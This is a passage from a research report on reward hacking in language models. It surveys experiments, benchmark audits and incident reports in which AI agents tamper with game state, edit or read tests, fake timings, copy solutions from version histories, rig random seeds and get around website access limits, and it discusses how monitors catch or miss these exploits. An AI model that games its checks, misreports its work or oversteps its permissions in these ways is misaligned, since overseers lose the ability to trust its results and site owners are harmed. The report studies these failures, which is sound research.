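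Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception. Its rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general warning, and was still 16.3% when the prompt told it not to read that folder. The warning may have prompted it to look for something, but the experiment did not test this. For the other models, the most specific instructions worked best, but designers can only write such instructions for flaws they already know about.

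The monitoring in this study detects only the planted exploits, so a model that used another flaw counted as honest. The rates are therefore lower bounds on cheating in these environments. They also depend heavily on the type of exploit. Four of the models cheated on 78–100% of the problems in ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems with tests that contradict the instructions, but on at most 2% of those in EvilGenie, another benchmark. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four with the planted folder and the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

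### Changing the board instead of playing

In Palisade Research's 2025 study, *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, models had to beat a chess program and could access the code that ran the game. Some reasoning models altered the stored game state instead of playing. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, names OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 as models that did this. This is an implementation exploit because the rules of chess allow a position to change only through legal moves.

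*Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes a similar experiment with tic-tac-toe. A perfect player never loses this game, so a model facing one cannot win without cheating. The most common exploit was to edit the file that stored the board, such as by removing the opponent's pieces or taking an extra turn. Some models instead changed the code that decided who had won, or replaced the opponent's program with a weaker one. When the prompt asked models only to avoid losing, they often quit the game. Quitting is closer to a rule exploit, like pausing Tetris just before losing, because players are free to quit most games.

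These cases show how knowledge can replace a long search. Suppose changing the board requires a specific 20-character command. A standard keyboard has 95 printable characters, so a program typing at random would produce that command about once in 4 × 10³⁹ attempts. A language model can write it on the first attempt because it has learned how people edit files.

### Loopholes in regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies rule exploits. Its benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated settings in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two come from real regulations with loopholes that institutions later closed. The researchers removed the later amendments and used them as an answer key. Another 20 have planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes into fictional worlds.

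Training repeats four steps:

1. The model reads the regulations, how outcomes earn points and a list of loopholes that are already closed, then writes several plans.
2. A second language model acts as the simulator. It translates each plan into actions from a fixed list and works out the score. The first model never sees this list or how the actions affect the outcome.
3. Training makes the higher-scoring plans more likely.
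4. The program turns each successful loophole into a new prohibition and adds it to the list in the prompt.

The prompt contains no instruction to look for loopholes. In a setting about airline tickets, the model earned a point for each dollar it saved and 50 points for arriving. It learned to recommend a single plan that combined several tricks, including buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments in the answer key.

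The table compares training with three methods that leave the model unchanged. Each number is the average percentage of the loopholes listed in the answer key that the method found.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large batch of answers | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
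| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, where 90.85% of the strategies it found matched a known loophole. But the model had already found 53.75% of the loopholes in a single batch of answers before training, and training added only 7.5 percentage points. In the fictional settings, training did worse than sampling from the original model. Liu and colleagues took the real loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, so the model may have read about many of them before the experiment. The result is therefore good evidence that a reward can lead a model to produce loopholes nobody asked for, but weaker evidence that the model discovered them by trial and error.

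The trained model may have been exploiting the simulator rather than the regulations. Human reviewers accepted 89.8% of a sample of the simulator's translations from plans to actions. Liu and colleagues also found that the model could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and concluded that it was not targeting the simulator's preferences. This second check is not very informative, since the Q-learning robot exploits its program but cannot describe what it exploits. The match with real amendments is better evidence. A language model judged the matches and agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 examples.

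These results can't show whether language models are better at finding loopholes in rules or bugs in software. Liu and colleagues measured the share of known loopholes that a model found after many attempts, whereas Roth, Samanta and colleagues measured the share of short runs in which a model used a bug.

### A timing flaw found through training

Reinforcement learning can also lead a language model to find a flaw in its scorer that nobody planted or mentioned. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write faster programs for graphics processors (GPUs). They used KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks, and rewarded each correct program for its speed compared with a reference program.

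In the first version of the training, 82 of the 250 resulting programs (32.8%) appeared faster than they were. A GPU can process several queues of work at once, but the benchmark's timer followed only the main one. These programs moved work to other queues, so the timer stopped before they had finished. This made the overall speed-up appear to be 18 times. After the researchers fixed the timer and other flaws, the average speed-up was 3.12 times.

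The prompt did not mention how the timer worked. It contained two earlier programs with their scores, and instructions to explain why the better ones were faster and then write an improved version. The model had also trained on working GPU programs, and using several queues is a common way to speed them up. It may therefore have tried this as a legitimate improvement, received an unexpectedly high score and repeated it. In that case, human knowledge in the training data made the behaviour likely and the reward reinforced it, without the model needing to represent the timer's fault. It may still have represented the fault, since Li and colleagues did not test for this.

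In a related project, *Kevin* (2025), a small model was supposed to write its own GPU programs but often copied or called the reference program instead. When every program it wrote itself failed, the copies were probably the only attempts that earned a reward, so training reinforced them heavily, as in Deng and colleagues' experiments. The researchers switched to a more capable model partly to avoid this problem, but that model still found ways to leave the hardest part of a task to the reference code.

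*Maco-RL* (2026) reports another exploit that nobody planted. Models being trained on software tasks found the solutions in the projects' version histories or in leftover copies of the code. A programmer would know to look in these places, so knowledge from human text probably helped more here than it did with the GPU timer.

Training can also change how readily a model uses what it knows. Thaman compared two models with the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, which was then trained mainly on examples, used exploits in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was then trained through reinforcement learning. In one task, R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never opened the required model file, and submitted an empty one with made-up results. The two models presumably started with similar knowledge of software,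 so the difference probably comes from their later training. Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the gap, because that training also differed in other ways.

### Supplying knowledge before training

In Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers taught a model about the exploits before it could earn rewards from them. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, they trained the model on synthetic documents and on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which uses a similar design, reports that the model's instructions in Anthropic's study also included hints about the exploits.

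These experiments were meant to find out what else changes in a model that has learned to exploit its scorer. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, summarises the result as misaligned behaviour on unrelated tasks and reproduces the experiment with open models. Supplying the exploits ensures that there is something to study, but it means these experiments can't show whether the models would have discovered the exploits unaided. The GPU study provides evidence about discovery but did not examine how the model behaved on other tasks.

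EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models were very slow to learn to use the exploits unless the prompt asked them to look for some.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of prior examples more directly. A model had to combine several numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It could rewrite both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test. It earned a reward if the test passed, and the researchers separately checked whether it had solved the original problem.

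With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the other models, first training them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, were cheats that had been included because they passed the test. After the same reinforcement learning, two of the models cheated more than 80% of the time at their peak. Two others stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated at all.

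The extra training could have caused this in some other way, so the researchers removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the process with one of the two most affected models. Its cheating rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly. The model could read and edit the test in both versions, so access to the scorer's code did not lead to frequent cheating without the small number of examples that contained cheats.

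The examples may also have influenced how models cheated. A model that had found the exploit through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target to a number it could reach. One that had seen the examples nearly always replaced the test with one that would pass, much as o4-mini had done. The two models differed in size, so the examples may not be the only reason they cheated differently.

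The second model also began to cheat more on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, by copying the expected answers from the tests into its code. Of its solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% were cheats before any of this training and 38% were afterwards. It had therefore learned something more general than a fixed sequence of edits, though not necessarily an explicit idea of a flawed scorer.

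### Copying a teammate's cheat

An agent can also learn about an exploit from another agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on problems from ImpossibleBench. One test for each problem had a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specifically for the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

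Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents might copy a cheat because it shows them a method or because its acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed. Several of the experiments help to separate these explanations.

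| Change | Agents who cheated before the change | Agents who cheated after it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted, with no cheat shown | 4 of 68 | 30 of 68 |
| Showing a working cheat with no author | 4 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Removing the "accepted" labels from the record | 81 of 84 | 74 of 84 |
| Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |

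The first row shows that many agents already knew how to cheat, because they did so after reading one sentence about acceptance, without seeing an example. But permission does not explain all the cheating, since most agents still copied a cheat when its acceptance had been reversed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. Vaid concludes that acceptance acts as permission, but acknowledges that the record may also show agents how to cheat.

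The effect lasted as long as the conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The models' weights never changed, so the agents in the first group were carrying the exploit over from what they had read.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. In smaller teams, warnings reduced cheating. When the record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did so after one honest teammate posted a warning, and 2 after two warnings.

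Agents that knew of a cheat did not always use it. In 84 trials, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. Vaid argues that the model could probably have cheated, since it had recognised the fault.

### Stated reasoning and what a model knows

Language models often write out their reasoning, which can show some of what they know. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes where a model used an exploit. In many of these rationales, the model presents the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. For example, R1-Zero described submitting the made-up results as giving priority to a valid submission in limited time. A rationale like this shows that the model had worked out what the script would accept, but not whether it regarded the script as faulty.

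An agent's written reasoning can also leave out the actual cause of a decision. Vaid's agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because it was accepted, but Vaid gives more weight to the experiments that changed the label. Vaid also measured the internal activity of a small open model on a scale where 0 corresponds to working alone and 1 to being told that cheating is permitted. The model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The uncertainty ranges overlap considerably, so this is only weak evidence that the model treated acceptance as permission.

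Liu and colleagues asked their trained model to review its own strategies, and on average it identified only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It may have used the others without recognising them as loopholes, or recognised them and not said so, but its answers don't show which.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues treat repetition as further evidence that models exploit bugs deliberately, because a model that has exploited a bug once almost always does so again. Repetition makes an accident unlikely, but it doesn't show that the exploit is deliberate, because the corridor robot also repeats its exploit without understanding why it works.

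Changing the source code a model can read would be a more direct test. Researchers could show it code with a bug that the running game does not have. A model that relies on the code would try to exploit the bug and fail, while one that had learned from playing would not try. Researchers could also leave a bug in the game and show the model corrected code. If the model still found the bug at the usual rate, it could not have been relying on the code to find it.

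## Audits of benchmarks and systems in use

When researchers plant a flaw, they know where it is and can count how often models use it. Benchmarks and real computer systems also contain flaws that nobody planted. Auditors look for these by trying to cheat the tests or by reading records of what agents did. Most audits start with a finished model, so they can measure how often it cheats under given conditions but can't show how it learned to cheat.

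### Asking agents to cheat

Many public benchmarks have agents work at a computer's command line, and each task comes with its own program for checking the result. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested how many of these checkers an agent can get past in *Terminal Wrench*. They gave agents 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks and told them to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. In more than 40,000 trials, agents found a possible exploit in 395 tasks. Further trials on those tasks confirmed that 331 were exploitable, or 18% of the original set.

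The resulting dataset contains 3,632 successful exploits by three models. The table shows how the researchers labelled them. The last column uses this report's definitions and is not part of the dataset.

| Category | Exploits | What the agent did | Most likely kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Wrote code that passes the tests but has no real logic | Rule |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Made up the expected output without computing it | Rule |
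| Constraint loophole | 849 | Followed the letter of the task but not its intent | Rule |
| Structural extraction | 529 | Read the checker's code or the answers | Implementation |
| Binary hijacking | 428 | Replaced or altered system programs or libraries | Implementation |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Used a trivial method that happens to pass | Rule |
| Mutable-input tampering | 322 | Changed shared data through a side channel | Implementation |
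| Keyword gaming | 312 | Added unused code to satisfy an automatic check | Rule |
| Metric spoofing | 236 | Manipulated timers, counters or scores | Implementation |
| Security downgrading | 80 | Weakened security while reporting compliance | Unclear |
| Deceptive rationalisation | 38 | Described an exploit as legitimate | Neither |

Suppose a task asks for a program that can sort any list, but the checker tries only three lists. An agent can pass by storing the three sorted lists. This is a rule exploit because the checker compares the outputs as its author designed it to, and the agent takes advantage of a weak specification. If the task instead rewards speed, altering the timer to get credit for a speed the program never reached is an implementation exploit. The table's classification is approximate, because a program that doesn't do the task can also pass because of a bug in the checker,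 and some authors may not mind if agents read the checker's code.

An exploit can have several labels, so the counts give only a range for each kind. The four implementation categories have 1,515 labels in total, and the largest has 529, so between 15% and 42% of the exploits have at least one of these labels. Rule exploits appear to be more common in this dataset.

The agents cheated successfully in 58% of the trials on the selected tasks, but this is not an estimate of how often they would cheat in normal use, because the prompt told them to look for exploits and the researchers had chosen tasks in which earlier agents had found exploits. The first stage also averaged more than 21 trials per task, and one success was enough to make a task a candidate. Over 21 trials, an exploit that works one time in 20 has about a two-thirds chance of succeeding at least once. The 18% figure is better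 understood as a rough lower bound on the share of tasks that an agent could exploit if it tried.

The models also responded differently to the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42% of its trials, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Bercovich and colleagues then tested whether a language model could recognise the exploits from records of the agents' work. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, the model caught 82% of the exploits when it could read the agents' comments and 44% when it saw only their commands and the results. When the researchers rewrote the comments to remove any mention of cheating, detection got worse, especially for constraint loopholes and trivial methods, which look like ordinary work. Audits that rely on such records may therefore miss more rule exploits than implementation exploits.

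### Passes that agents did not earn

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing attempts from evaluation runs on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the agent received full credit without properly solving the task. They count it as a violation only if the record shows a specific way of cheating, contains evidence that the agent knowingly chose it, and links it to the grade.

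The other unearned passes usually point to a faulty task or checker. In one, an agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, when the grading criteria required an existing one. The agent should not have received full credit, but nothing suggests it was trying to exploit the checker.

Violations normally require evidence of intent, so the audit cannot test whether exploits require knowledge. The corridor robot, for example, would never commit a violation, no matter how often it went through the gap where the wall was missing.

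One language-model judge classified each pass, a second challenged the decision, and another model settled disagreements. Two of the researchers also classified 39 attempts and agreed with each other on 31. The automated judges gave the same classification for all 31, but these were presumably the easier cases.

The highest rates came from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix bugs and add features in real software projects. The table shows the share of passed tasks in each category. Where possible, the shares are based on tasks that models from the same company had in common.

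| Model | Passed tasks | Violations | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4% |

GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 have similar numbers of unearned passes, but almost none of GPT-5.1 Codex's show evidence of deliberate cheating, while all of Claude Opus 4.7's do. A single "reward hacking" rate would hide this difference.

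In many of the violations, agents copied the solution from the project's version history, as the models in *Maco-RL* did. The benchmark's designers meant to present each project as it was before a programmer wrote the solution, but the history still contained the later version. This is an implementation exploit because the solution does not exist in the intended environment.

On the other four benchmarks, no model had a violation rate above 13%. The rates therefore depend heavily on what the tasks let agents access. Luo and colleagues kept each run's original settings, including whether agents could use the internet or the version history, so some differences between models may come from the settings.

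The newest models' low violation rates are hard to interpret, and Luo and colleagues do not attribute them to better alignment. A model that stops cheating may also fail the task, which removes the task from its total. This effect explains only a small part of the drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. On the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5 had violations in 67% and Fable 5.1 in 11%.

The researchers also repaired three tasks and had agents attempt them again. In one task, an early repair blocked access to the version history, and the recorded exploit failed when replayed. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. A replay tests only the route an agent already used, so checking whether agents will find another requires new attempts.

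Another task required agents to build a digital description of an industrial robot. Three models downloaded an existing one instead. After the researchers blocked internet access, only one new attempt succeeded, but it showed that the task could still be solved honestly.

### Choosing a lucky random seed

One violation in this audit is particularly good evidence that the agent knew about the implementation. GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a program for Core War, a game in which programs fight each other in a simulated computer's memory. It read the simulator's source code and found that the simulator could use numbers in the competing programs to calculate its random seed, which determines the random choices in each battle.

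The model then added a number with no function to one of its instructions. It tried 32 values, ran 100 battles with each, and kept a favourable one. Against one opponent, its program won 24 battles with one value and 40 with another. Luck can account for this much variation. If a program wins 30% of its battles in the long run, the best of 32 sets of 100 battles will have about 39 wins on average.

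Under the rules of Core War, an unused number cannot make a program fight better, so gaining an advantage from one is an implementation exploit. The advantage would disappear in a simulator that chose its seeds differently.

A search without any knowledge of the code could have found the same exploit. An evolutionary search that made random changes to the program and always used this simulator would also keep unused numbers that happened to produce good results. This is the simulation optimisation bias that Muratore and colleagues described, with random seeds instead of friction values. Knowing the code made the search more efficient, because the model could choose a change that affected only the seed instead of waiting for one to appear by chance.

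*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an early version of the benchmark, an agent ran its own code on the grading machine instead of completing the task.

These records show what the agents did, but not how they learned to do it. The Core War model could have relied on what it had read about random number generators, habits that earlier reinforcement learning had rewarded, or both. Luo and colleagues mention that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported its agents looking for answers through unintended routes during reinforcement learning. Training can therefore provide opportunities to learn such behaviour, but DeepSeek's report does not establish how the audited models acquired it. To find out, researchers would need to test earlier versions of the same model and know which exploits its training had rewarded.

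### How the measurement affects the rate

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 for exploits in 2025. According to Luo and colleagues, METR found exploits in 30.4% of attempts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that o3's access to the scoring function may have contributed to the difference, which would fit the idea that information about the scorer makes exploits easier to find. However, the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

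METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to obtain information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Both are implementation exploits, because the designers did not mean to make this information available. METR also counts forbidden strategies that involve no bug as cheating, so its overall rate does not separate these from implementation exploits.

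METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
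| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating attempts as failures may underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating, while excluding them removes much of the data on long tasks. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

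Judges may disagree about what counts as cheating even when they read the same records. Fu and colleagues had four language models judge 2,272 attempts to repair faulty software systems. Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% as at least suspicious, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 20%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 28% and GPT-6 Astra 68%. The judges agreed more on how to rank the attempts by suspicion than on the threshold for flagging them. They placed between 0% and 3.2% of attempts in the most serious category, in which an agent planned to pass the checks without making the intended repair.

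MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) says that several sources have observed exploits becoming longer and their steps more complex. Since long exploits are hard to find by trial and error, models may be relying more on knowledge to find them. But models also receive more training and work on longer tasks than before, which could produce the same trend.

### Proofs that pass a faulty checker

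Some of the clearest implementation exploits occur in mathematics, because the rules of logic do not depend on the program that checks a proof. Many researchers train models to write proofs in Lean, a programming language with software that checks each step. The word "sorry" can stand in for a missing step in a Lean proof, and a scorer should reject any proof with such a gap.

According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), Ren and colleagues reported in 2025 that the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had exploited a flaw in Lean 4.9.0. Lean's "apply?" command searches for a known result that could complete a step. Under some conditions, this version of Lean failed to record a gap in the proof when the model used the command, so it accepted mathematically invalid proofs.

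An incomplete proof is not a proof even if Lean accepts it, so judging this case doesn't require guessing what the designers intended. The model may still have exploited the fault in Lean without detecting it. People use "apply?" while working on proofs, so the model could have copied the habit and then been rewarded when Lean accepted the result. This explanation is untested, as is the similar one for the GPU programs that caused false timings.

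A proof checker can also work correctly and still accept a proof of the wrong statement. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) warns that models may use coding tricks to produce fake proofs that Lean accepts. To catch them, its developers wrote a program that compares the structure of the original problem with that of the submitted proof, which can reveal that a model has changed the problem and proved something easier. In that case, Lean has checked the proof correctly, and the fault lies in a scorer that did not check that it proved the original statement.

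Geometry can produce a similar gap between the rules and the checker. Suppose a program must place four different points on a flat surface so that all six distances between them are equal. This is impossible, because at most three points can be the same distance apart on a flat surface. But a checker that uses rounded numbers might accept distances that differ by less than a billionth of a unit. Four points packed into a space smaller than that would pass, because the distances between them would all be too small to differ by more.

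A search could find this solution without any information about rounding. If the search scores each arrangement by the largest difference between two distances, halving the size of the arrangement halves the error, so shrinking it keeps improving the score until the checker accepts the result. The designers could prevent this by using exact arithmetic or by requiring the points to be at least one unit apart.

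### Real websites and permissions

In most benchmarks, the same designers decide the agent's task and what its environment contains. On the internet, the person who gives an agent a task usually does not own the websites it visits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, in ways Anthropic had not intended. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. Like the earlier case reports, these cases show that such behaviour occurs, but not how often.

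The report divides the cases into four groups. In one group, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. This counts as an implementation exploit if it helped Claude complete its task, because neither Anthropic nor the server's owner intended the software to allow it.

In another group of cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website without permission, or when it should have recognised that doing so was inappropriate. The form may have worked as its owner intended. Unlike most games, a website can let visitors do things they are not allowed to do. If submitting the form did not help Claude with its task, the submission was a mistake rather than an exploit of either kind.

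Claude also worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. These cases are harder to classify because Anthropic withheld some technical details to protect the organisations involved. A site's owner might have made a programming error or left a second route to the data open without considering that anyone would use it. Either would be a failure of abstraction in Krakovna and colleagues' sense.

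In the remaining group, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. The services presumably worked as their owners intended, so Claude was following their rules, but it was also exploiting the implementation of the tool, which failed to enforce a limit that Anthropic had set.

The distinction between exploiting the rules and exploiting the implementation still applies outside simulators if it refers to a particular system and the intentions of the people responsible for it. It does not determine whether an action is permitted or how much harm the action causes. An agent can do serious damage through a form that has no bugs. To prevent this, developers would have to limit what the agent can submit, require approval for sensitive actions, or train it to recognise when it lacks permission.
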